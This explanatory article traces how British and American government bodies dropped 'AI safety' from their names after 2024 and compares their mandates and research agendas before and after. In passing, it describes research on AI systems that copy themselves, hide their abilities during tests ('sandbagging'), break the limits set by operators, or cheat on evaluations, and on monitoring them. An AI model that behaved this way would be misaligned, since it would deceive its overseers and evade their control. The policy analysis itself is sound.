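# Governments' move away from the term "AI safety" after 2024

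## What "AI safety" meant to governments before 2025, and what has been renamed since

Since 2023, governments have used "AI safety" to mean the study and prevention of serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI), whether through misuse, accidents or systems that escape human control. Some users of the term also include bias and other social harm. In early November 2023, Britain hosted an international "AI Safety Summit" and opened an AI Safety Institute, and the United States announced an institute of the same name. The British institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and, in autumn 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The summits have also dropped "safety" from their name.

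Observers disagree about what the move away from "AI safety" means. Governments may have lost interest in the risks, dropped some of them, or continued the same work under other names. Judging which happened requires knowing what the term covered when governments used it, which was a broad range of things.

### How governments took up the term

The term "AI safety" comes from researchers, and *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) traces it to discussions from the mid-2000s about whether a future machine of human or greater ability would remain beneficial to people. British policy took up bias before AI safety. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) recounts that a House of Commons committee raised the problem of biased systems in 2016, and that a House of Lords committee concluded in 2018 that the real risks were "far more mundane" than superintelligent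 machines. The National AI Strategy of 2021 still dealt mainly with bias, lack of transparency and disruption of the labour market, and proposed work on catastrophic risks only in a section at the end.

The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 changed the UK government's priorities on AI. The government set up a Foundation Model Taskforce, renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce ("frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) and then made it a permanent body, the AI Safety Institute. The technology secretary told a House of Lords committee by letter that the Prime Minister had announced the institute on 26 October 2023 and that the government had published its functions and scope on 2 November (Donelan, 2023, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*). The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, remarked on the "bevy of names" in *National Institutions for AI Safety*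 and judged that the purpose had stayed the same throughout. The British body had already changed its name twice before the change that drew attention, so a new name alone is weak evidence of a new purpose.

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and resolved to continue their work through, among other things, "future international AI Safety Summits". SiliconANGLE's *28 countries sign Bletchley Declaration on AI safety* (2023) reported that South Korea planned to host the next summit within six months and France another about a year later.

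Ministers gave the British institute three jobs: to test advanced AI systems, to carry out basic safety research and to pass information between governments, companies and the public. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government's founding paper, states that the institute was not a regulator, would not declare any system "safe" and would not take responsibility for decisions to release a model. The American institute was in a similar position. The White House placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency, and leading companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it. Neither institute could stop a release. Because they had hardly any legal powers to lose, evidence of any decline has to come from changes in their funding, staff, access to unreleased models and freedom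 to publish.

South Korea and Britain held the second summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, where ten countries and the European Union agreed to link their institutes in an international network. The American departments of Commerce and State hosted the network's first meeting in San Francisco, according to NIST, which also announced a joint test by the British and American institutes of a model before its release (a "pre-deployment evaluation"). Yet the Seoul meeting was titled the "AI Seoul Summit", and the leaders listed innovation and inclusivity beside safety as its aims. It is hard to treat 2025 as a clean break, because the summit's title had dropped "safety" nine months before the Paris meeting, while the institutes that kept the word in their names were still increasing their cooperation.

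### What the word covered

The Bletchley Declaration uses "safety" in both a wide and a narrow sense. It opens by pledging that all AI should be "safe", human-centric, trustworthy and responsible. It later lists safety among many issues that need attention, including fairness, privacy and the mitigation of bias. It then describes the "particular safety risks" of frontier models, which could arise from intentional misuse or from unintended "issues of control" where a system does not follow human intent. The governments were most concerned about these risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and also mentioned disinformation.

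The British founding paper is more specific because officials had to decide what to test, and it lists four areas. "Dual-use capabilities" meant help that a model could give to criminals or weapon-makers. "Societal impacts" covered biased outputs, discrimination, privacy, manipulation and effects on democracy. "System safety and security" meant studying whether a model's safeguards hold against people who try to break them. The last area was loss of control, the risk that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and cannot be corrected. Tests for this would look for the ability to deceive operators, to copy itself or to adapt to attempts to intervene. The paper also states that "Both AI safety and security are in scope", which later argument tends to overlook. Security was already part of the safety institute's work in 2023, so adding the word to the institute's name in 2025 did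 not add a new subject, but it left open what happened to the other areas.

Lin and his co-authors distinguish safety from security by intention. They define safety as the property of a system that avoids causing unintended harm, and security as the property of a system that withstands deliberate attack. They illustrate the difference with a message $m$ sent over a noisy line. The sender attaches a checksum, $S = \mathrm{CRC}(m)$, a short number computed from the message, and the receiver computes it again to see whether noise has corrupted anything. This works against accidents, but an attacker on the line can alter the message and compute a new checksum to match. To guard against that, the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key, $S = \mathrm{MAC}(m, k)$. A defence built for accidents may be useless against an attacker, and the two kinds of work need different tools and often different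 people.

In one of their examples, a medical AI system protects patient data well but gives worse advice to some groups because of bias in its training, which is a failure of safety. In another, a self-driving car drives well in ordinary traffic but lets an outside hacker in, which is a failure of security. If the hacker then takes control and crashes the car, both safety and security have failed.

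Loss of control, which doesn't require an attacker, falls on the safety side of this line, as does bias. Misuse is harder to classify. Lin and colleagues count deliberate exploitation, such as tricking a chatbot past its filters, as a security matter. But they note that the *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of a study that governments agreed on at Bletchley, puts malicious use under safety and reserves "security" for resistance to technical interference such as cyberattacks and leaks. Experts therefore differ on whether asking a chatbot for help with a chemical weapon is a safety problem or a security problem. Lin and colleagues are proposing how people ought to use the words, and they concede that actual usage is inconsistent.

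British ministers have since used "security" in another sense, to mean the security of the public. In a letter explaining the new name to a parliamentary committee, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, pointed to chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse (Kyle, 2025). A fraudster can harm the public by using a model exactly as its makers built it, without attacking any AI system. The name "security" alone does not settle whether an institute covers loss of control. The engineers' definition would exclude the subject, but a definition based on danger to the nation might keep it if officials think the danger grave enough.

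### The renamings

| Date | Old name | New name | Who announced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–11 February 2025 | AI Safety Summit (2023), AI Seoul Summit (2024) | AI Action Summit | France, as host |
| 14 February 2025 | AI Safety Institute (Britain) | AI Security Institute | Peter Kyle, at the Munich Security Conference |
| June 2025 | U.S. AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Howard Lutnick, commerce secretary |
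| 29 September 2026 | "Artificial intelligence" and "AI" in federal communications | "Super intelligence" and "SI" | President Trump, by executive order |
| By 12 October 2026 | CAISI | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | NIST, on its website |
| 13 November 2026 | Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (Pentagon) | Department of War Super Intelligence Office | Department of War |

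Two of the changes came within a week, as Kyle spoke in Munich three days after the Paris summit (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift*). The American change followed in June. Nextgov, in *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025), interpreted it as a sign of the new administration's preference for innovation, but added that the centre would still evaluate the safety of systems. In both countries, a new party had come to power since the institutes were founded, Labour in Britain in July 2024 and the Republicans in Washington in January 2025. New governments often rename what they inherit, so part of the change may be ordinary party politics.

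The later entries in the table, from autumn 2026, concern the word "artificial" rather than "safety". The White House's September order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), was aimed at that word. Trump's complaint was that "it's not artificial. It's very powerful", as MeriTalk reported in *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. By then the American centre no longer had "safety" in its name. The Pentagon's office, which never had, changed its title under the same policy while its programmes continued without interruption, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The autumn 2026 changes are therefore weak evidence about the move away from "safety", and the three changes made in 2025 are the relevant ones.

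A draft bill from the House Science Committee (2026) would establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" within NIST, which would bring the American title closer to that of the UK's AI Security Institute.

### Three readings and how to test them

On the mildest reading, only the names changed. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Chris MacKenzie of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation called the American change a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". If he is right, the lists of tasks from before and after should differ only in vocabulary, budgets should continue on their earlier path, and staff should still test the same sorts of models for the same dangers. A group that wants the centre to survive has good reason to stress continuity, so a comparison of the documents should count for more than the group's opinion.

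An institute has narrowed if it has dropped some of its subjects. The British statement quoted in GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* suggests narrowing, since it rules out a focus on bias or freedom of speech. If the institute has narrowed, at least one of its four areas from 2023 will be missing from its later documents, and its staff will eventually stop publishing on that area. Budgets are a poor guide because a ministry can spend more than before on fewer subjects.

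Demotion is the loss of money, authority or attention. Documents are almost useless for detecting it, because a centre can keep its full mandate but lack the people to carry it out. Signs of demotion would include cuts, unfilled posts, lost access to models, and advice that nobody in government acts on. The Associated Press, in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), put the American centre's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. That is small, but it shows a demotion only if the centre once had more money or if its duties have outgrown its budget.

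Some signs fit more than one reading. A fall in published research may mean that an institute has lost its staff, or that officials now treat its findings as secret. Such secrecy would be an effect of what political scientists call securitisation, which means presenting an issue as a security threat so that exceptional measures or secrecy seem justified. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) expressed a related worry, that the British institute was turning towards defence and national security. When the White House asked officials of the American centre to report to it informally, critics told the Associated Press that they feared political interference, while others expected the centre to gain prominence and perhaps money. More than one reading may be correct. Britain may have narrowed its institute and also given it more weight, while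 the United States did something else.

The motive for a name change is also hard to judge. People sometimes drop a name to protect the work. If a new minister dislikes the word "safety", officials who care about the tests may give it up to keep the laboratory, the staff and the agreements with companies. The documents would then suggest a retreat even though the work had barely changed. A well-meaning minister may also choose a stronger-sounding name and leave the body without funds. Letters, speeches and testimony are evidence of motive, but judging the effect requires budgets, tests and publications, and a finding about one does not carry over to the other. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick announced the American change with an attack on "censorship and regulations" but kept the centre's evaluations of dangerous capabilities.

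Governments can also address AI safety under terms that few people would think to search for. In October 2026 CAISSI and two security agencies published voluntary guidance on what they call an "SI control incident". The Vanguard USA, in *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, describes this as an event in which AI agents take significant actions that break the limits set for them, without instruction from their operator or an attacker. The British paper of 2023 used a plainer term for that danger, "loss of control", and classed it under safety.

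## What the British documents say about the change from "safety" to "security"

Four British texts show which risks the institute was meant to study before and after its renaming. The first is the founding paper, which the UK government published in November 2023. Ministers announced the new name on 14 February 2025 in the UK government press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained the change in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee. The fourth text is the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, which dates from 2025 and was still on its website in 2026.

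| Risk | Founding paper (November 2023) | Press release (14 February 2025) | Letter (24 February 2025) | Research agenda (on the website in 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Named | Named | Named | Named |
| Cyber-attacks | Named | Named | Named | Named |
| Fraud | Not named | Named | Named | Scams, under criminal misuse |
| Child sexual abuse | Not named | Named | Named | An "emerging area" |
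| Bias and discrimination | Named | Ruled out as a focus | Ruled out, left to other programmes | Not named |
| Manipulation and persuasion | Named | Not named | Not named | Named |
| Loss of control | Named | Not named | Named, in other words | Named |

Bias is the only risk in the table that was part of the 2023 plan and has not reappeared. The press release doesn't mention loss of control or manipulation, but the institute's agenda discusses both at length.

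### The founding paper of 2023

In the founding paper, AI safety meant understanding, preventing and mitigating harms from AI. These harms could be deliberate or accidental, affect one person or the whole world, and be physical, psychological, social or economic. AI security meant protecting AI systems from attackers who might disrupt, damage or steal them. Under those definitions, every danger Kyle later cited to justify the name "security" would have counted as safety in 2023. The new name fits the institute's work only if "security" means the security of the public, the wider sense that ministers adopted later.

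The plan included testing models for bias, and officials suggested that the institute might also build tools to look for bias in training data. They also proposed research on the "filter bubble" effects of personalised assistants. The paper does not mention freedom of speech, so when ministers said in 2025 that the institute would not work on it, they were ruling out a subject that the institute had never announced. The most closely related work in the paper was testing whether models could help with large disinformation campaigns, which someone who regards such work as censorship might have objected to.

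### The press release of February 2025

In the press release, Kyle promised that the institute's work "won't change". Officials also called the announcement a "reset" and the institute "revitalised" in the same text. They announced a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, and look for ways to stop abusers using AI to make sexual images of children. They also wrote that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The new team and the dropped subject are hard to reconcile with Kyle's promise.

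The two claims are compatible if hardly anyone at the institute was working on bias. Ruling the subject out would then change little in practice, and the new team would add to work that otherwise continued. Kyle (2025) later made roughly this argument in *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament on 24 February, describing the new name as a better reflection of "the priorities they have always focussed on".

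The wording changed in those ten days. According to the press release, national security and protection from crime "will become founding principles" of Britain's approach to AI from that day. In the written statement, they "will continue to be a driving principle". The later wording suggests more continuity, though the difference may be due to who drafted each text. Even then, the government's wording was inconsistent. Kyle told Parliament that the institute's work "doesn't centre on" bias, as though it never had, but wrote in a letter the same day that the institute "will not" focus on it, which could describe a change.

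The entry for the *AI Safety Institute* in the UK government's online register has a closing date of 14 February 2025 and gives the reason as "changed_name". This is evidence that the same organisation continued under a new name, but it does not show whether what the organisation studies has changed.

Ian Hogarth, who has chaired the institute since it opened, went further than Kyle and said in the press release that its focus had been on security "from the start". The founding paper partly supports his claim. Dual-use capabilities came first on its list of areas for testing. Officials argued that only governments could run tests that need very sensitive knowledge, and they planned to draw on experts from defence and national security.

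But the same list included societal impacts and loss of control, with no indication that they mattered less. The AI Safety Institute announced in its third progress report, after almost eight months of work, that Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, would join as a research director to lead its work on societal impacts. The institute had 23 technical researchers at the time, and a body of that size is unlikely to appoint a director for something outside its focus. Hogarth may be right about where most of the effort went, but his claim is too narrow as a description of what the government set out to do in 2023.

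Journalists drew opposite conclusions from the announcement. Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* reported that the institute would drop bias, free speech and "the risks of AI" in favour of cybersecurity and crime, and Infosecurity Magazine used the heading "AI Safety Is Dead, Long Live AI Security". MLex's *UK changes AI 'Safety' to 'Security' Institute with new cybercrime, CSAM remit* (2025) described a "broadened role" that extended beyond existential risks to fraud and child abuse. The OECD policy database entry *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) also refers to a "broader mandate" that covers both safety and security, though it misdates the renaming to January 2025.

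MLex had noticed what the change added. Computing had noticed what it removed but overstated it, since officials had promised continued research on "the most serious risks" of AI. The press release did not say that those risks still included systems that escape human control, so reporters who relied on it could not have known. Computer Weekly's *Government renames AI Safety Institute and teams up with Anthropic*, which follows the release closely, does not mention the subject either.

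### Loss of control and the different audiences

In the letter to Onwurah, Kyle cited the *International AI Safety Report*'s warning that risks may come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. He wrote that the full extent of these risks was unknown, but that the country could not safely ignore them as it put AI into its economy and infrastructure. He repeated the passage almost word for word in the written statement and added that the institute would be "critical to this mission".

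Kyle's speech on 14 February, the day of the renaming, shows that ministers had loss of control in mind even though the press release left it out. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said the institute's scientists wanted to understand how AI could "undermine human control". He also said that losing control of advanced systems "would be catastrophic" and "must be avoided at all costs", which is stronger than anything in the letter or the written statement. It is therefore unlikely that ministers dropped the subject and later restored it, perhaps after complaints, as the other texts alone might suggest.

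The difference in audience is a plausible explanation. The press release was for newspapers and the public, and officials tied it to the Plan for Change, the government's programme for growth and living standards. Readers already know what fraud and child abuse are, but a system that deceives its operators takes longer to explain and fits poorly with a promise of "more money in people's pockets". People at a security conference are more used to hearing about dangers that have not happened yet. Even there, Kyle said that Britain rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists", which somewhat distanced him from the campaigners whose warning he was partly repeating.

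Members of Parliament had another reason to care, because Onwurah's committee scrutinises the department and could easily have compared the letter with the founding paper. Leaving out one of the original four areas would have prompted a question. It may also be that separate teams wrote the texts and nobody compared them. Whatever the reason, anyone who reads only the press release will think the institute narrowed its focus more than it did.

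### The reasons for the new name, and AI Now's objection

Kyle argued in both Munich and the letter that the change matched what the public expected of such an institute, but he cited no survey in either. His main reason was national security, which he supported with the institute's own results. In 2024, he said, models had for the first time performed at PhD level on sets of chemistry and biology questions, and every model the institute tested was vulnerable to attempts to bypass its safeguards. These findings are a good reason to do more work on misuse but a weaker reason to change the name, because the institute obtained them while it was still called the AI Safety Institute.

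The government also expected economic benefits, and its press release said a revitalised institute would raise public confidence in AI and so encourage businesses to use it. Officials had made almost the same argument for "safety" in 2023, when they wrote that improving it would "pave the way for increased adoption". The hope of economic benefits therefore explains the choice of "security" only if ministers thought "safety" had come to suggest restrictions. Kyle may have thought so, since he took care to tell the Munich conference that the institute's testing was "not a barrier to market access".

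In the press release, the government also announced an agreement with Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. The government's new Sovereign AI unit and the company were to look for uses of AI in public services and scientific research. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company would continue to work with the institute on evaluations. The agreement was with the unit and gave the institute no commercial role, but the government now hoped for economic benefits from a company whose models its own institute was testing.

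Khlaaf (2025), the chief AI scientist of the AI Now Institute, argued that evaluations must be independent of any industry partnership. She was more concerned about the turn towards defence, which she inferred from the AI Security Institute's partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the research arm of the Ministry of Defence. If the armed forces used frontier models, adversaries might exploit the models' weaknesses or extract sensitive data from them. She warned that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" in the name of security could lead to models being cleared for use before they were ready.

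The documents support only part of this. Kyle said the laboratory would help assess the dual-use scientific capabilities of frontier models, which is different from preparing those models for the armed forces. The founding paper had already provided for help from defence experts, so the connection with defence was closer in 2025 but not new.

Khlaaf's worry about superficial scrutiny is harder to dismiss, because the government had become less willing to publish. In 2023 officials promised that the institute would "make its work available to the world", except for findings that were unsafe to share. In Munich, Kyle said that the institute would take a leading role in testing models from any country, and that the government would share the results with allies but could not discuss them publicly. The research agenda leaves out all details of the work on dual-use science. There are obvious reasons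 not to publish tests of whether a model can help to make a weapon, but this is the secrecy that political scientists associate with securitisation, and outsiders cannot judge how thorough the tests are.

### Where the work on bias went

Some of the criticism concerned ethics. For example, GovInsider interpreted the renaming as a turn away from building reliable and ethical systems. Kyle answered in both the letter and the written statement that his department dealt with bias elsewhere. He named the Fairness Innovation Challenge and the department's work on "AI assurance", which means checking that AI systems do what their suppliers claim and that organisations use them responsibly.

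The Fairness Innovation Challenge was a grant competition that was almost over when Kyle cited it. It had opened on 16 October 2023 and closed on 13 December, fourteen months before his letter, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2023). The UK government's *AI Fairness Innovation Challenge winners announced* records that four projects won up to £130,000 each to tackle bias in higher education, healthcare, finance and recruitment. Contracts Finder (2025), the official register of government contracts, lists a £37,040 contract under the challenge with King's College London, which ran until 31 March 2025, five weeks after the letter. The department published its conclusions that December in the UK government's *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025), which put total funding at just over £465,000.

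The work on AI assurance lasted longer. The department still had a head of AI assurance in June 2025, when she helped judge a start-up competition described in Responsible AI UK's *Responsible AI IGNITION Startup Hackathon Wraps with Bold AI Solutions* (2025). In July 2026, however, the Prime Minister broke up the department, to which Kyle had referred his critics, and divided its functions among others. The UK government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, gives the Cabinet Office responsibility for AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and the AI Security Institute. It does not specify who takes over AI assurance or work on bias. Officials may have continued both under a broader heading.

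Even while they ran, these programmes differed from what the founding paper had proposed. In 2023 officials planned for the institute's own researchers to test the most advanced models for biased outputs, using its access to the companies. The grants helped a few organisations deal with bias in particular settings such as recruitment, and their total value was less than one per cent of the £66 million that the AI Security Institute reports receiving each year. Kyle's reply is evidence that ministers had not abandoned bias altogether. It does not answer the objection that nobody had taken over testing frontier models for it, and this is the clearest case of narrowing in the British documents.

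### The mission and research agenda in 2026

The institute's official mission hardly reflects its new name. *AI Security Institute*, the UK government's web page for the body, gives the mission as providing governments with "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI" and developing and testing ways to reduce them. The mission does not mention crime or national security. The founding mission, to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from advances in AI, was more ambitious but no broader in scope. The institute also still uses the word "safety". In the agenda, it describes itself as the largest government team in the world working on "AI safety and security research", and in June 2026 it published a joint statement with Germany on "advanced AI safety and security".

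The research agenda covers six areas of risk: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. These leave out bias but include other parts of the old "societal impacts" area. Researchers on human influence run laboratory studies of whether chatbots can manipulate people, and of the one-sided emotional attachments that users may form to them. Societal resilience, which the institute describes as new in 2025, includes overreliance on AI, labour market disruption and instability caused by interactions between AI agents. All of these problems can arise without a criminal or a hostile state. The institute added societal resilience in the same year that it became a "security" institute, which suggests that the name does not determine the work.

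The agenda states two slightly different criteria for which risks belong on the list. In one passage, the institute gives priority to risks that could cause severe and widespread harm "or" threaten national security. In another, it chooses risks that could cause such harm "and" threaten national security. Under the stricter wording, a grave harm to society that did not threaten national security would fall outside the institute's work. Mass overreliance on chatbots might be such a harm, yet the institute includes it, so in practice the looser wording seems to apply.

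Three sections of the agenda cover loss of control. The autonomous systems team has built 50 tasks to test whether a model could copy itself across the internet, and it plans to study "sandbagging", where a model hides its abilities during a test. The control team looks for ways to limit the damage from a system that works against its operators, for example by having other models monitor it. The alignment team studies how to prevent systems from trying to cause harm, including systems far more capable than people. In March 2026, Narayan confirmed in a written answer to Parliament that the institute was researching whether AI could evade human control (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

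By October 2026 British ministers counted loss of control of AI, which engineers would class as a safety problem, as part of security, and they planned to deal with it through security law. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reported that Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, would amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to help protect organisations from "loss-of-control" risks, with provisions for reporting serious incidents and near misses.

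Criminal misuse has its own team and an equal place with cyber misuse in the agenda, but that does not show how much effort the institute put into each. For cyber misuse, the institute had built more than 80 automated tests and also had human experts probe the models. For criminal misuse, its researchers sent models requests for help with crimes, using only text and one question at a time, and had another model grade the replies. Images of child sexual abuse, which were prominent in the press release, appear in the agenda as a subject the institute was beginning to explore. In an undated post, the AI Security Institute was still advertising for someone to lead the criminal misuse work. Its 2026 research summary gives alignment, control and autonomy as examples and leaves out criminal misuse.

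The team at the centre of the ministers' announcement may therefore have been one of the smaller ones. It is also uncertain how much work the institute was doing on bias, which ministers ruled out. The founding paper listed bias under one of four areas that early tests would "likely" cover, but did not give staff numbers for each. The documents show that ministers removed bias from the institute's declared scope in 2025, but not how much research stopped as a result.

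## The American centre's two renamings and the order to say "Super Intelligence"

The Commerce Department created the American institute in November 2023 to support duties that President Biden had given the department in an executive order the month before, according to Nextgov's *NIST unveils strategic vision for AI safety work* (2024). Donald Trump revoked that order when he took office in January 2025 and signed one of his own. Republicans had promised to replace Biden's order with AI development "rooted in free speech and human flourishing", a phrase quoted by The National (2026). The institute survived the revocation and kept its name for more than four months afterwards.

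Lutnick did not seem hostile to NIST, the institute's parent agency. At his confirmation hearing he praised it for having "some of the greatest scientists in the world" (Fortune, 2025). The new administration was less receptive to the word "safety". A former senior Commerce official told Axios (2025) that being "allergic" to the word might have no effect in the short term. The official was more worried that the government would see less of the most powerful models.

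### The partners' new terms

In March 2025 the institute issued a new version of its agreement for joint research with outside scientists. The Australian trade magazine B&T, relaying a report in Wired, wrote that NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members. NIST now wanted partners to "reduce ideological biases". Earlier agreements had encouraged researchers to find and correct biases related to gender, race, age or wealth. The new one also left out the development of tools to track misinformation.

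B&T's account is second-hand and depends on Wired for its details. If Wired was right, officials took "safety" out of the institute's research agreements while the word was still in the institute's name. The general direction is better supported. *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (Whitford, 2025) reported that Trump's directive against "ideological bias" had begun to reach government scientists and their public partners. In a presentation on its AI work, NIST (2026) listed a White House instruction to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change" from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI.

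The partners belonged to a consortium that began in 2024 with about 200 members and grew to about 280. On 29 May 2026 NIST removed "Safety Institute" from its name and called it the NIST AI Consortium. Existing members had to sign an amendment accepting the new scope, which MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* summarises as measurement, innovation and adoption. The consortium kept some work on bias. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* lists six task groups, including one on chemical and biological security and another on the bias and limitations of generative tools. British ministers, by contrast, had said outright that their institute would not focus on bias. The American group may not be studying what the earlier agreements meant by "bias", however, because the administration also uses the word for political slant.

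### Lutnick's statement of 3 June 2025

On 29 May, five days before the institute was renamed, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported, citing two unnamed sources, that officials planned to keep "safety" in the name. One of the sources had seen an early draft of the press release, which gave the body largely the same responsibilities as before. Either somebody removed the word at the last minute or the sources knew only of a name that others had already rejected. In both cases, officials seem to have drafted the duties while "safety" was still a candidate for the title, so the final title is a poor guide to what they meant by those duties.

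The U.S. Department of Commerce presented the new centre as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". Lutnick said "censorship and regulations" had long been used "under the guise of national security", and that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards". In his next sentence, he promised that AI systems would "remain secure to our national security standards". The following day, Carvão (2025), a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, called this language "somewhat contradictory".

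The complaint is also hard to reconcile with the institute's record, since it had no power to regulate anyone. Lutnick gave no example of censorship, though he may have been thinking of the work on misinformation and bias that NIST had reportedly removed from the partners' agreement. He objected to the misuse of "national security", yet it was the only justification for testing that he kept. The word "safety" appears in the statement only in the institute's old name, and the department gave no explicit reason for dropping it.

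The department gave the centre six tasks:

1. Write guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry to develop voluntary standards.
2. Make voluntary agreements with AI companies, and lead unclassified tests of capabilities that may threaten national security.
3. Assess American and rival systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition.
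4. Look for security flaws and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems, including backdoors, which are hidden ways in for an attacker.
5. Develop and run tests with other agencies, including the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies.
6. Represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, and help to ensure American dominance of international AI standards.

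The centre's national security tests were to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The department did not define "demonstrable". On a strict reading, the word covers only risks that existing models can be shown to pose already, which in June 2025 might have excluded most of what researchers meant by loss of control. A looser reading is also possible, because "such as" leaves the list open and laboratory tests can show a model evading its instructions as well as helping with a cyber-attack. The centre's later work fits the looser reading. By March 2026 it had published research on how AI agents cheat on evaluations to get higher scores, which can happen without an attacker.

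The six tasks call for a search for "covert, malicious behavior" only in adversaries' systems, although American models could also behave deceptively. The department's introduction is more even-handed and mentions "vulnerabilities and threats" in both American and foreign systems. An official could cite that passage to justify studying deception by American models, but none of the tasks covers the subject.

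### What the department kept, dropped and added

The Commerce Department set out the institute's earlier mission in a strategic vision published on 21 May 2024. NIST summarised its philosophy in two principles, that beneficial AI depends on AI safety and that AI safety depends on science. ANSI's *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024) describes a remit that covered dangers to the public and to people's rights as well as to national security. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Strategic Vision for Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute (AISI)* lists the goals as advancing the science of AI safety, spreading its practice and supporting coordination between countries.

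| | Strategic vision, May 2024 | Lutnick's statement, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Advance the science, practice and adoption of AI safety | Help industry to test, use and secure commercial AI |
| Risks | National security, public safety and individual rights | National security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" |
| Tests | Advanced models, to identify and evaluate new risks | American and rival models, with extra checks on rivals' models |
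| Guidelines | Assessing and reducing risks | Measuring and improving security |
| Other countries | Coordination on AI safety | Opposition to "burdensome" regulation, and dominance of standards |

Most of the activities in the left-hand column continued. The centre would still test models, write guidelines and stay inside NIST. The department dropped individual rights and public safety from the list of risks, though national security still covers some threats to the public, such as chemical attacks. The new list is most likely to leave out harms that involve no enemy or weapon, such as dangerous medical advice from a faulty chatbot.

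The centre's work on competition and its duty to oppose foreign regulation were new. That duty fits awkwardly with testing, because if the centre's scientists find that a model is dangerous, a foreign government may cite the finding as a reason to regulate American companies, which the centre is supposed to prevent. Cooperation with other countries continued, however. In March 2026 NIST listed the British institute among the bodies that had a memorandum of understanding with the centre.

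The wording of the agreements with companies changed in a similar way. In August 2024 NIST announced its first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, under the title *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) describes new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI as supporting research tied to national security. The new agreements built on earlier partnerships that officials had renegotiated to fit Lutnick's directives and the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025. Both sets of agreements let the government examine models before and after their release.

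By March 2026 the centre's official priorities had moved further from the 2024 text. In its presentation that month, NIST gave the centre five focus areas:

- supporting the spread and adoption of AI in the American economy
- shaping the international environment to support the adoption of American AI
- tracking competition with China
- supporting the secure deployment of American AI
- protecting American AI from adversaries

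None of the five headline priorities refers directly to harm that AI might do to the public. But later in the same presentation, NIST describes tests for dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology, and a task force of several agencies that the centre leads. Officials linked most of the activities in the presentation to particular items in the Action Plan to show that the centre followed the president's policy, and they may have chosen the headline priorities for the same reason. The list is good evidence of what officials thought worth stressing in 2026, but less so of how the staff spent their time.

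The Action Plan also called for evaluations of whether Chinese models followed Communist Party "talking points and censorship", and the centre reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek advanced the party's narratives. American officials were therefore still studying political content in AI, even as they were removing misinformation from a general framework.

### How observers read the 2025 change

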